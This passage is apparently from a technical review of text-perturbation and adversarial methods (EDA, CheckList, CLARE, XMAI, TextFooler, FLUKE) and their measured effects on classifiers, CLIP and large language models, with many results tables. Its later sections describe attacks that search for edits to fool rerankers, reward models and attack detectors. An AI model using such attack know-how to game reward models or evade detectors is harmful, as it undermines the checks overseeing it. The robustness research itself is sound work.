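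The reply holds if the noise resembles what the classifier will meet and if a reader would still choose the original label. A dropped "the" or a typo in "films" meets both conditions. Swapping two distant words, as EDA does, or replacing "human comedy" with "homo funniness" fails the first. Few people write like that, so a failure on such text is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in use. Deleting "didn't" fails the second. People do leave out negations by accident, but no reader could tell from "I enjoy the 3 films" alone that the writer meant the opposite, so a classifier shouldn't be expected to.

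Copies whose correct label has changed count against the classifier that reads them better, so they can also mislead a tester who only wants to know which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose again that 60 of the 1,000 edited reviews have changed labels, and that two classifiers each get 780 of the other 940 right. Classifier A gives 54 of the 60 their new label. Classifier B, which more often ignores a "not", gives only 20 their new label. Scored against the old labels, A gets 786 right and B gets 820, so the test picks B. Scored against the correct labels, A gets 834 and B gets 800.

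## The four methods on the same data

The results so far for random deletion, EDA, CheckList and CLARE come from different datasets, models and measures, so they don't show which method has the largest effect. Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar (2023) ran all four on the same texts in *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning*. They used the TextAttack versions as baselines for their own method, XMAI, which adds details from a picture to the text that describes it.

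### Two tasks that pair text with pictures

In the retrieval task, a model reads a caption and has to find the photograph it describes. The captions came from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the model was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns pictures and texts into vectors and ranks the pictures by how close they are to the caption. The measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

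MRR = (1 / *N*) × Σ (1 / rank of the right picture),

where *N* is the number of captions. A caption scores 1 if the right picture comes first, ½ if it comes second and 0.1 if it comes tenth. Changes near the top therefore dominate the average. In one example, an XMAI edit pushed the right picture from 104th place to 506th, which lowered that caption's score by less than 0.01. Ramshetty and colleagues describe the pool of pictures once as all 5,000 and once as a subset of 1,000, so their MRR is hard to compare with scores from other papers.

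The entailment task is closer to ordinary text classification. It uses SNLI-VE, where each item pairs a picture with a sentence called the hypothesis. The model decides whether the picture shows that the hypothesis is true (entailment), shows that it is false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The model was METER (2022), which combines CLIP's image encoder with RoBERTa. Both models are old by now and can use the picture, so the results may not carry over to text-only classifiers.

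Ramshetty and colleagues kept TextAttack's default settings, except that they told EDA to change 20% of the words instead of 10%. They measured how close each edited text stayed to its original by sentence similarity and by two scores that compare words. BLEU measures how many of the edited text's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the original. METEOR matches single words and puts most weight on keeping the original's words, so inserting a word costs little. Here are the results for 25,010 captions:

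| Method | Captions changed | New words per caption | MRR | Similarity | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.632 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deletion | 100% | 0.00 | 0.581 | 0.948 | 0.758 | 0.910 |
| EDA | 99.9% | 0.68 | 0.570 | 0.914 | 0.647 | 0.931 |
| CheckList | 7.5% | 0.08 | 0.630 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| CLARE | 99.8% | 0.98 | 0.567 | 0.899 | 0.749 | 0.947 |
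| XMAI | 99.8% | 1.66 | 0.536 | 0.924 | 0.623 | 0.969 |

And for 17,859 hypotheses:

| Method | Hypotheses changed | New words per hypothesis | Accuracy | Similarity | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 79.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Deletion | 100% | 0.00 | 74.2% | 0.892 | 0.632 | 0.853 |
| EDA | 99.6% | 0.56 | 71.9% | 0.878 | 0.541 | 0.900 |
| CheckList | 8.4% | 0.09 | 79.1% | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
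| CLARE | 99.8% | 0.99 | 63.2% | 0.804 | 0.592 | 0.911 |
| XMAI | 92.5% | 1.27 | 64.3% | 0.873 | 0.621 | 0.963 |

CheckList's similarity and BLEU scores on the hypotheses may be swapped, because similarity is higher than BLEU in every other row for edited texts. Correcting this would not change the order of the methods.

CLARE was also by far the slowest of the four, at roughly three seconds per caption, or 20 hours for the whole set. This estimate is based on XMAI, which took about 0.2 seconds per caption and ran 14.8 times as fast as CLARE. Deletion, EDA and CheckList edited tens or hundreds of texts per second.

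### CheckList rarely found anything to change

Captions such as "a man riding a wave" seldom contain names, places, numbers or contractions, and CheckList changed only 1,879 of the 25,010, or 7.5%. Dividing the drop by coverage gives a rough figure for the captions that did change:

0.002 / 0.075 ≈ 0.027.

This calculation assumes that CLIP originally did as well on these captions as on the rest. The published scores are rounded, so the true drop could be from about 0.013 to 0.040. Even 0.040 is less than deletion's drop of 0.051. On the hypotheses, the same calculation gives a drop of about 1 percentage point, and at most 2.4, compared with 5.0 for deletion.

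Low coverage therefore explains much of CheckList's tiny effect, but probably not all of it. Its edits also seem to have been milder than the others, especially on the hypotheses. Some of the remaining drop may come from edits that made the text inaccurate rather than from weaknesses in the models. For example, if a picture shows three dogs and CheckList changes the caption to "five dogs", the caption no longer describes the picture.

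### EDA and deletion had similar effects

EDA lowered MRR by 0.011 more than deletion did, and accuracy by 2.3 points more. Their different settings could explain much of this gap. In a ten-word caption, EDA at 20% makes two edits, while deletion at the default 10% removes one word. In a hypothesis of fewer than ten words, both make one edit, although a swap moves two words.

The EDA scores also pool four operations. When a user requests one copy, TextAttack's version applies one of them at random, and the word counts suggest that this happened here. Only synonym replacement and random insertion add new words. Almost exactly half of the captions (12,492) gained a new word, as did 8,876 of the hypotheses. About a quarter of the EDA copies were therefore probably deletions, and the published scores don't separate their effect from that of the other operations.

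Deletion also has a different meaning in retrieval. Ramshetty and colleagues assume that a more specific caption should rank the right picture at least as high as a vaguer one, so a vaguer caption may rank it lower. If "red" is deleted from "a red car by a lake", other photographs of cars by lakes fit just as well, and a lower rank for the right picture is correct.

### CLARE probably changed many labels

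CLARE lowered accuracy on the hypotheses by 16.0 points, more than twice as much as EDA. On the captions, the two drops were almost equal, at 6.5 and 6.2 points. CLARE probably had a larger effect on entailment because one added word can change the correct label.

If the picture shows a woman reading and the hypothesis is "A woman is reading", the correct label is entailment. CLARE might insert a word to make it "A French woman is reading", which the picture neither confirms nor rules out. The correct label is now neutral, but METER loses a point for predicting neutral. Deletion usually removes a detail, and a true sentence tends to remain true with less detail.

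METER's results fit this explanation. Precision and recall, two ways of averaging a classifier's success over the labels, were equal on the texts edited by deletion and EDA. On CLARE's texts, precision was 65.2% and recall 63.1%, which can happen when a classifier shifts many of its predictions to one label. Ramshetty and colleagues do not give results for each label, so this evidence is only suggestive.

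TextAttack skips CLARE's similarity check for texts of fewer than 15 words, and the METEOR scores for deletion show that most of these texts were shorter than that. Apart from a small penalty for breaking up word sequences, METEOR is

10*PR* / (*R* + 9*P*),

where *P* is the share of the edited text's words that match the original and *R* is the share of the original's words that survive. Deleting one word from a text of *n* words gives *P* = 1 and *R* = (*n* − 1)/*n*. The reported scores of 0.910 and 0.853 correspond to captions of ten or eleven words and hypotheses of about seven. CLARE therefore ran without a meaning check on nearly all the hypotheses and most of the captions.

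METEOR also gives a rough idea of which operations CLARE used. An eleven-word caption scores about 0.99 after one insertion and about 0.90 after one replacement. CLARE's average was 0.947, so insertions probably made up at least half of its edits. Merges score lower than replacements, so any merges would imply a larger share of insertions. Li and colleagues tested the three operations separately, but only in attacks on a news classifier.

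### Drop against similarity

The order of the four methods is the same in both tasks, whether they are sorted by the similarity they lose or by the damage they do:

| Method | Similarity lost, captions | MRR lost | Similarity lost, hypotheses | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.1 points |
| Deletion | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.108 | 5.0 points |
| EDA | 0.086 | 0.062 | 0.122 | 7.3 points |
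| CLARE | 0.101 | 0.065 | 0.196 | 16.0 points |

CLARE caused the largest drops and CheckList the smallest, but CLARE also moved the texts furthest from their originals and CheckList the least. Four methods are too few to tell whether CLARE is better at finding weaknesses or caused larger drops because it changed the texts more. On the captions, CLARE lost almost twice as much similarity as deletion did but lowered MRR by only about a quarter more.

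Running EDA, CLARE and random deletion on the 1,879 captions that CheckList could change would compare all four methods at equal coverage. This requires only a record of which captions changed. These captions contain names and numbers and may be harder or easier than average.

To compare the methods at equal similarity, a tester could sort the edited copies into similarity bands, such as 0.90 to 0.95, and compare the methods within each band. Setting only a minimum similarity is not enough, because one method's copies could cluster just above it while another's stayed near 1. Making the same number of edits per text would also help, but people would still have to read a sample from each band.

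### XMAI's lead came from consulting CLIP

XMAI had the largest effect on retrieval, even though its captions stayed closer to the originals than EDA's or CLARE's. It finds objects that appear both in the picture and in the caption, puts a blank before each one and has BERT propose three words for the blank. It scores each word as

λ₁*p* + λ₂*s* + λ₃*d*

and inserts the one with the highest score. Here *p* is BERT's probability for the word, *s* is the word's similarity to the attribute that an object detector found in the picture, and *d* is the distance, according to CLIP, between the picture and the new caption. The weights λ were 1, 5 and 5.

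The last term makes XMAI an attack in the retrieval task, because CLIP was also the model under test. The other four methods never consulted it. Ramshetty and colleagues ran versions of XMAI that used only one term, and these show how much the choice of word mattered:

| How XMAI chose among BERT's three words | MRR | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Caption closest to the picture, according to CLIP | 0.672 | 0.932 |
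| Word closest to the detected attribute | 0.593 | 0.929 |
| All three terms | 0.536 | 0.924 |
| Caption furthest from the picture, according to CLIP | 0.499 | 0.917 |

The version that used only the detected attribute lowered MRR from 0.632 to 0.593, a smaller drop than deletion, EDA or CLARE caused. When CLIP helped choose the words, the same kind of edit could lower MRR to 0.499 or raise it to 0.672. Similarity to the original captions hardly changed, so this gap comes almost entirely from word selection. Giving XMAI ten proposals per blank instead of three also increased the damage, lowering MRR to 0.476.

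Ramshetty and colleagues ran CLARE as an augmenter, without any such selection, so its 0.567 is weak evidence of how far CLARE's attack could have lowered the score.

### EDA's operations one at a time

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) came closer to a fair comparison, though only for EDA's four operations. They tested synonym replacement, insertion, swap and deletion separately, each at five strengths, alongside AEDA's punctuation insertion, six kinds of typing or scanning error, and changes of style. They ran 12 models on five tasks, including retrieval with CLIP and entailment with METER.

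Each edited text had to reach a minimum similarity to its original. If it failed, Qiu and colleagues edited the text again, up to 100 times, and dropped it from the benchmark if no edit passed. This removes some of the worst edits, but two operations may end up with different sets of texts. The check compares the two texts without using the picture. One of their examples inserts "old" into "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples", and nothing in the original caption indicates how old the strainer is.

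In retrieval, single-letter errors hurt performance more than edits to whole words or sentences. Keyboard typos and replaced letters were among the most harmful changes, and inserted punctuation was among the least. A reader can still understand "An orange metal bowk strainer filled witj apples", while deleting or replacing a word may remove information the reader needs. A model's score can therefore drop most because of errors that people can easily correct.

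*RoCOCO* (2023) suggests why image-and-text models often withstand word edits. It describes an experiment that replaced two to five words in each caption with random words from BERT's vocabulary. Even with four words replaced, the model BLIP sometimes still picked such a caption as the best match for a picture. These captions often kept one correct keyword, such as "motorcyclist". The results indicate that such models rely heavily on a few words and make little use of the sentence as a whole.

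The small drops from deletion and EDA may reflect overstability rather than good understanding. If CLIP finds a picture mainly through the word "motorcyclist", deleting another word or swapping two words will rarely lower its score.

### Text-only classifiers in NL-Augmenter

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) collected 117 edits from more than a hundred contributors and tested many of them on ordinary text classifiers. The edits include random word deletion; synonym replacement and insertion; swaps of names, cities and numbers; contractions; and word replacement by a masked language model. They cover most of what the four methods do, though not always with the same rules.

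The comparison used four classifiers: RoBERTa models for short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB) and inference (MNLI), and a BERT model for question matching. For each classifier, a random fifth of the validation texts was edited, with only one text of each pair changed in the two-text tasks. The results include both coverage and the drop in accuracy.

Their averages are for groups of edits. Each cell gives the share of texts changed and the drop in percentage points:

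| Group of edits | SST-2 | Question matching | MNLI | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to words (25–30 edits) | 67%, 5.8 | 61%, 5.0 | 64%, 4.4 | 73%, 2.4 |
| Edits to letters (1–2 edits) | 100%, 16.5 | 100%, 12.5 | 95%, 31.0 | 100%, 26.0 |
| Edits that remove text (1–2 edits) | 100%, 4.5 | 74%, 6.5 | 81%, 10.0 | 100%, 0.0 |
| Contributors say meaning is always kept (19–22 edits) | 65%, 9.8 | 63%, 7.4 | 61%, 11.2 | 72%, 9.9 |
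| Contributors say meaning may change (17–20 edits) | 78%, 5.5 | 73%, 5.2 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.5 |

As in retrieval, letter edits did more damage than word edits, though the average for letter edits covers only one or two of them. Word edits had the least effect on IMDB, even though they changed a larger share of its texts. IMDB reviews are long, so the classifier still has plenty of other evidence when one word changes.

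In the last two rows, edits that supposedly keep the meaning lowered accuracy more than edits that may change it, in all four tasks, even though they changed fewer texts. Dhole and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on surface forms instead of meaning. They also warn that contributors assigned the labels by hand and may have been inconsistent. Either way, the result is a reason not to read too much into the order of the four methods above, since across a wider range of edits the drop in accuracy does not simply grow with the change in meaning.

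The published results include an edit that adds text and has 0% coverage on SST-2 but a 94-point drop in accuracy, which casts doubt on the other figures. An edit that changes nothing can't lower accuracy, and the classifier's original accuracy was 94%, so the run most likely failed and was scored as zero. In a group of 20 edits, that entry would add 4.7 points to the average drop.

The other figure is for an edit that replaces letters with similar-looking ones, such as "y" with "v". It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 47%, and the row with the matching drop lists a coverage of 50%. If accuracy on the unchanged half stayed at 91%, accuracy on the changed half would be about 3%. Random guessing among three labels would give 33%, so the coverage figure is probably wrong. Dividing each drop by its coverage is the right idea, but these coverage figures may not be reliable enough for it.

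### Label-preserving and label-changing tests

*NL-Augmenter* averages over groups, and *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) does something similar with a smaller set of 23 existing edits, from CheckList, EDA and TextAttack, and 18 new ones. Most of these edits should keep the label. The others, which the paper calls "sibylvariant", change it in a known way, for example by turning "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza" or by joining two news stories on different topics, where the classifier should recognize both topics.

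The experiment used BERT classifiers for six datasets of news, encyclopedia entries, questions and reviews. For each of eight ways of choosing edits, it drew 100 sets of 100 tests per dataset, or 480,000 tests in all. Label-changing tests exposed the most errors on five of the six datasets. Most of the label-preserving edits were small, such as writing out a contraction, and the paper attributes their weaker results to BERT having already learned to handle such variation during pretraining. The exception, a method that extracts a text's key concepts and has a language model write a new sentence around them, exposed more errors than the other label-preserving methods.

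The result fits the weak effects of CheckList and random edits elsewhere, but it can't be used to rank them, because each test in the mixed pipeline combined two randomly chosen edits. The label-changing tests may also be harder. Texts that mix two topics need a different scoring rule, which gives credit for finding both labels in the right proportions, and the classifiers had trained only on single-label texts. The paper argues that such tests are fair because training on them raised accuracy on ordinary texts. That argument is weak, since EDA can also help in training while producing sentences nobody would write.

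### How the edits looked to readers

Ramshetty and colleagues had people judge the edits of only one of the four methods, CLARE. They showed five crowd workers 100 pictures, each with one caption edited by CLARE and one edited by XMAI. Most workers preferred XMAI's caption for 63 pictures and CLARE's for 26. XMAI had an advantage because it uses the picture as input, while CLARE could add details that weren't there, as when it called a table in one picture "round". The workers judged which caption described the picture better, so their answers don't show how often CLARE's edits changed a correct entailment label.

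Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TextFlint*, had people rate similar edits in text-only tasks. For each kind of edit and each task, three native speakers rated 100 originals and their edited versions from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether a native speaker might have written the text) and for grammar. These are the ratings for restaurant reviews in which the task is to find the sentiment about one aspect, such as the food:

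| Edit | Closest to | Plausibility, original → edited | Grammar, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | CheckList | 4.01 → 4.02 | 4.04 → 4.01 |
| Names and places | CheckList | 4.18 → 3.99 | 3.94 → 3.97 |
| Numbers | CheckList | 4.35 → 4.13 | 4.10 → 3.67 |
| Words from a masked language model | CLARE | 4.23 → 4.14 | 3.93 → 3.75 |

Number swaps got the worst ratings, which fits the odd sentences that TextAttack's version can produce, and contractions had almost no effect. The plausibility ratings of the originals range from 4.01 to 4.35, even though all of them are unedited texts from the same task, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are probably noise. The raters didn't label the texts, so the scores don't show whether the edits preserved the sentiment.

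## How large language models respond to the same kinds of edit

Most of the classifiers in the experiments so far were small models such as BERT, trained on labelled examples of one task. Many developers now skip that training and prompt a large language model with an instruction and the text to classify. These models still change their answers after small edits. On film reviews they mostly do so less often than BERT, but they still have trouble with negation and with typing errors that affect many words at once. None of TextAttack's four augmenters is designed to produce either kind of edit.

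### How FLUKE makes and checks its edits

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests small classifiers and large language models on the same edited texts, drawn from six tasks. Four involve classification: judging the sentiment of SST-2 film reviews, spotting contradictions in a dialogue, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and labelling names in a sentence. The other two are solving school mathematics problems and following written instructions.

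GPT-4o wrote the edits, with a separate instruction for each of 17 kinds of change, and a program discarded versions that changed more characters than expected. For the classification tasks, crowd workers then checked the remaining texts in two rounds. In the first, four workers per text judged whether GPT-4o had made the right kind of change and whether the text was still fluent. They accepted 93% of the rewrites into casual style but only 50% of the edits that replaced a simple word with one formed by adding a prefix or suffix. In the second, workers labelled the edited texts without knowing the original labels, and the researchers dropped any text whose label was unclear. That left about 100 texts for each kind of edit in each task. For the mathematics and instruction tasks, the researchers skipped the first round and did the second themselves.

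Because of the second round, FLUKE scores each edited text against its own label instead of assuming that the old one still holds. The unrobustness score is

*U* = (100 / *N*) × Σ |*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|,

where *N* is the number of texts, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the model gets the original of text *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and *m*ᵢ is the same for the edited version. A wrong answer that becomes right counts as much as a right answer that becomes wrong.

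With two labels, a text counts toward *U* if the model changes its answer when the edit preserves the correct label, or keeps its answer when the edit reverses the label. The score therefore adds oversensitivity and overstability, so a model can't do well on it by never changing its answer.

### Results on film reviews

Otmakhova and colleagues trained BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three small models, on each classification task. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (the version with 405 billion parameters) got only a prompt, as did GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason through a problem before answering. These are the *U* scores on film reviews for the edits closest to those of the four methods, with spelling and negation added:

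| Edit | Closest operation | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and related words | EDA's synonyms, CLARE's Replace | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Names, places and cultural terms | CheckList | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Shorter or longer text | Random deletion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Added opinion word | CLARE's Insert | 19.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
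| Spelling | None | 4.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Negation | None | 22.9 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Average of all 17 edits | | 6.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

FLUKE's tests match these edits only loosely. Its synonym test also uses broader terms, invented words and idioms. It replaces names with ones from regions that are rare in training data, so "Anna" might become "Dongxin". Its shortened texts stay grammatical, unlike the output of random deletion. It has no test for contractions or new numbers. Its closest test to a random swap exchanges two entities, changing "Bob sued Bill" to "Bill sued Bob".

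GPT-5 was about twice as stable as BERT on most edits, with an average score of 2.3 against BERT's 4.6 over the 15 edits other than negation and added opinion words. The gain did not extend to swapped names and places, and Claude 3.5 did worse than BERT overall. Each cell covers only 100 texts, so a score of 4 is compatible with a true rate from 1.6% to 9.8%, and most differences between two cells in the table could be chance. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also ran with settings that make their answers vary from run to run, which could account for some of the changes in their answers.

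Every model in the table did worst on negation except Llama 3.1, which did slightly worse with an added opinion word. The negation edits ranged from a plain "not" to "seldom" and double negatives such as "not unafraid", and they reversed the correct sentiment in 53% of the film reviews. The five large models all scored between 15.6 and 17.7 on negation, though they differed more on other edits. Part of the reason may be that several models disagreed with the same doubtful labels, since the workers' agreement on the sentiment of these texts was only 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

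In other tasks too, large language models show overstability most clearly on negation. In mathematics, for example, GPT-4o edited "one-fourth of the boys are on varsity" to "are not on varsity", which changes the answer. Negation had the highest score in mathematics for every model, and Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the original problems.

### Do fluent edits do more harm than typos?

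Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent changes, such as a new sentence structure or a casual style, hurt models more than corruption such as a misplaced letter. Their averages over all tasks support this strongly, but those averages don't cover all the tasks. For spelling, capitalization and punctuation, they leave out pronouns, named entities and instructions, apparently because the separate result tables use slightly different category names. Named entities are where capitalization did the most damage. The table compares the published averages with averages over all six tasks, calculated from the separate results:

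| Edit | Published average | Average over all six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2.9 | 4 |
| Punctuation | 2.3 | 4 |
| Capitalization | 2.7 | 6 |
| Synonyms and related words | 4.5 | 6 |
| Casual style | 11.3 | 9 |
| Singaporean English | 13.3 | 10 |
| Active to passive voice | 6.1 | 10 |
| Negation | 22.5 | 20 |

Fluent edits still do more harm than non-fluent ones, but by a smaller margin, and synonyms now do no more harm than capitalization. A spelling edit changes only a letter or two, while a rewrite into casual style or Singaporean English can change most of a sentence, so FLUKE can't separate the effect of fluency from the effect of changing more words. Only negation has an effect clearly different from that of the other edits.

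The claim that larger models cope better only with surface edits has a similar weakness. On the mathematics problems, the spelling score fell from 10 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 2 with 70 billion, and stayed at 2 with 405 billion. But the synonym score also fell, from 12 to 1, before rising to 5, and the casual style score fell from 16 to 6 and stayed there. Larger size seems to have helped with most edits up to 70 billion parameters, but very little with negation, where the scores were 22, 17 and 18.

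Reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek R1 averaged 13.0 when labelling names, against 7.4 for BERT. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit the text contained did not consistently improve its results.

### Typing errors on newer models

FLUKE's spelling edits are small. Damage to more of the text has a much larger effect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one letter in 10% of the words, either by replacing it with a neighbouring key or by swapping it with the next letter. They averaged accuracy over four sets of questions about reading, common sense and mathematics:

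| Model | Original text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning switched on than without it. Inserting fillers such as "um" hardly affected the smaller models, so longer text alone doesn't explain the losses. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to how a model splits text into tokens. A misspelling breaks a familiar word, which is often a single token, into unusual fragments.

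The mathematics results may overstate how fragile the models are, because most of the failures came from damaged numbers. If an edit turns 58 into 59, the correct answer changes too, and a model that solves the new problem is marked wrong.

GPT-5.4 is the newest model from a leading developer in these experiments, and already trails the strongest models of December 2026. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Their word edits included typos, deleted stop words and words split in two. For each question set they took the edit that did the most damage, which exaggerates the typical loss. The average drop was 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When Claude reasoned step by step, its average loss from the three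 most harmful word edits fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Paraphrasing had a much milder effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and the small Llama lost none, though GPT-5 lost 5.7. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, and they suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardizing the wording. These results seem to contradict FLUKE's finding about fluent edits, but FLUKE's fluent edits also include negation and dialect, which go well beyond paraphrase. On film reviews, GPT-5 scored only 1.0 for synonyms and 3.0 for casual style, so the two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

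Romanou and colleagues also found that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The order of models with similar scores changes easily, but a developer choosing between two of them would still want to know that their ranking depends on such edits.

Classification experiments with smaller models support the same conclusion. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports how well models identified what a user wanted from a short request. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points and at most 6.4. EDA can swap words that are far apart, so its swaps would probably lower accuracy more. Lowercasing and removing punctuation, which EDA's released code also does, made almost no difference. Typos lowered accuracy the most, and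 their effect varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B, which had the highest accuracy on clean text, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

Larger models usually withstand typos better. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted* (2026), heavy typos changed 16.0% of answers from a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% from a model with 9 billion. The smaller model changed at most 3% of its answers on medical cases, where other clues survived the damage, but 28% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which a few words settle the answer. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found that larger models lost less accuracy to heavy edits on French texts, but the probabilities they assigned to their answers were no more reliable.

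Letter edits also hurt GPT-4o more than synonyms did when it judged which of two long answers was better. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), TextFooler's synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%, while DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, lowered its scores by 9–10%.

### Larger classifiers trained on one task

Some developers still train their own classifiers, which can be far larger than BERT. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. On question matching, every model got more than 89% of the ordinary test pairs right. They also ran the 53 original CheckList tests for this task, which include sentences from templates as well as edits. Each model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of these tests and below 60% on 15% to 35% of them. On seven tests, no model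 scored above 60%.

Larger models usually did better on these tests, but the gains levelled off. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10 points from one model size to the next. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters did no better than T5 with 11 billion.

Sentiment classifiers have improved more. Gupta and colleagues tested them on film reviews that experts had edited slightly to reverse the sentiment. The best classifier labelled 95.7% of these correctly, almost the same as on ordinary reviews. This is good evidence against overstability on long reviews, where the experts could make the new sentiment clear. FLUKE's edits, which use "seldom" or "not un-" in a single sentence, are harder to classify.

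The models did worse at question matching. PAWS-QQP is a set of question pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, often because the order has changed. The best model got 50.9% of the pairs right, about what guessing would give. EDA's random swap would miss this weakness.

### How much attacks succeed

Gupta and colleagues also argue that the usual attack success rate exaggerates how vulnerable classifiers are. Their stricter rate additionally requires that the edit leave the correct label unchanged and that a separate detector fail to flag the text as an attack. GPT-4 judged the labels, with an estimated error of 10–20%, and the detector was a BERT model trained on TextFooler's edits.

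TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug's success rate on the same task fell by 51.5 points. The detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary texts on MNLI and 0.8% on AG News.

Whether an edit changed the label bears directly on whether the classifier made a mistake. GPT-4 judged that TextFooler's edits changed the label of about 40% of the MNLI texts, which agrees with the human studies that found attacks often change labels. Removing only those texts would leave a success rate of at least about 55%. The rest of the fall to 6% comes from the detector, which protects the system as a whole but doesn't show how robust the classifier is. The detector was also trained on TextFooler's own edits, which made them easy to catch, and the attacks never searched for edits that would fool the detector as well.

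BAE, which like CLARE generates its edits with a masked language model, got past the detector more often than the other attacks, but its edits also changed the correct label more often.

### Does training against simple edits help against masked-word swaps?

Li and colleagues found that training on CLARE's edits made a news classifier harder to attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training on one kind of edit also protects against others. Their models give each text a score instead of a label. A retriever finds passages that may answer a query, a reranker reorders them more carefully, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. The attacker edits a bad text until it scores higher than a good one.

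One attack made simple edits: inserting, deleting and swapping letters, or duplicating, deleting and swapping words. The other replaced words with suggestions from ModernBERT, a masked language model, much as CLARE's Replace does. Both used the same beam search, which tried up to 256 versions at each of at most 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues attacked each model before and after training it to give a text no higher score when it contains a simple edit. Each cell gives the attack's success rate and the average number of steps it took, counting 512 for an attack that failed:

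| Model | Training | Simple edits | Masked-word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 99.7%, 63 steps | 100%, 34 steps |
| Retriever | Against simple edits | 94.8%, 161 steps | 100%, 39 steps |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 94.2%, 122 steps | 93.8%, 88 steps |
| Reranker | Against simple edits | 75.6%, 270 steps | 90.7%, 115 steps |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 93.3%, 98 steps | 99.3%, 49 steps |
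| Reward model | Against simple edits | 67.0%, 256 steps | 96.0%, 71 steps |

The training more than doubled the number of steps that simple edits needed. It also slowed the masked-word attack by 14% to 47%, but that attack still almost always succeeded. Performance on ordinary data stayed about the same. Tamber and colleagues did not train any model against masked-word swaps, so their results don't show whether such training would protect against simple edits.

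Training the reranker against simple single-word edits did little to protect it against inserted sentences. Adding an unrelated sentence to a good passage raised the passage's score 21.1% of the time before this training and 23.0% of the time after it. Training with inserted sentences cut the rate to 0.2% but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with masked-word swaps.

The high success rates partly reflect the size of the search. After dozens of fluent replacements, a bad passage may no longer be bad. Tamber and colleagues count a success whenever the edited passage outscores the good one, so the number of steps is a better measure of the training's effect than the success rate.

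### A newer tool for editing prompts

TextAttack dates from 2020, and newer tools focus on prompts for language models. *perturber*, released by IBM in 2026, offers 68 edits through a Python library, a command line and a web service. Each call applies one edit. For rule-based edits, the same text, settings and random seed always give the same result. This fixes a problem with comparing published failure rates, since one study's "typos" may be quite different from another's.

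Some of its edits resemble those of the four methods but take more care with meaning:

| TextAttack edit | Nearest edit in *perturber* |
|---|---|
| Delete random words | Delete stop words, but keep negations and question words |
| Replace a word with any WordNet synonym | Choose a WordNet synonym for the sense used in the sentence |
| Replace a number with another number | Write the same number differently, such as 1,000 for 1000 |
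| Expand or contract | Contract only, or drop the apostrophe as a typo |

It has no edit that swaps names. Instead of a masked language model, it can use a larger model to paraphrase the whole text, change its style, or translate it into another language and back. Those rewrites may differ between runs.

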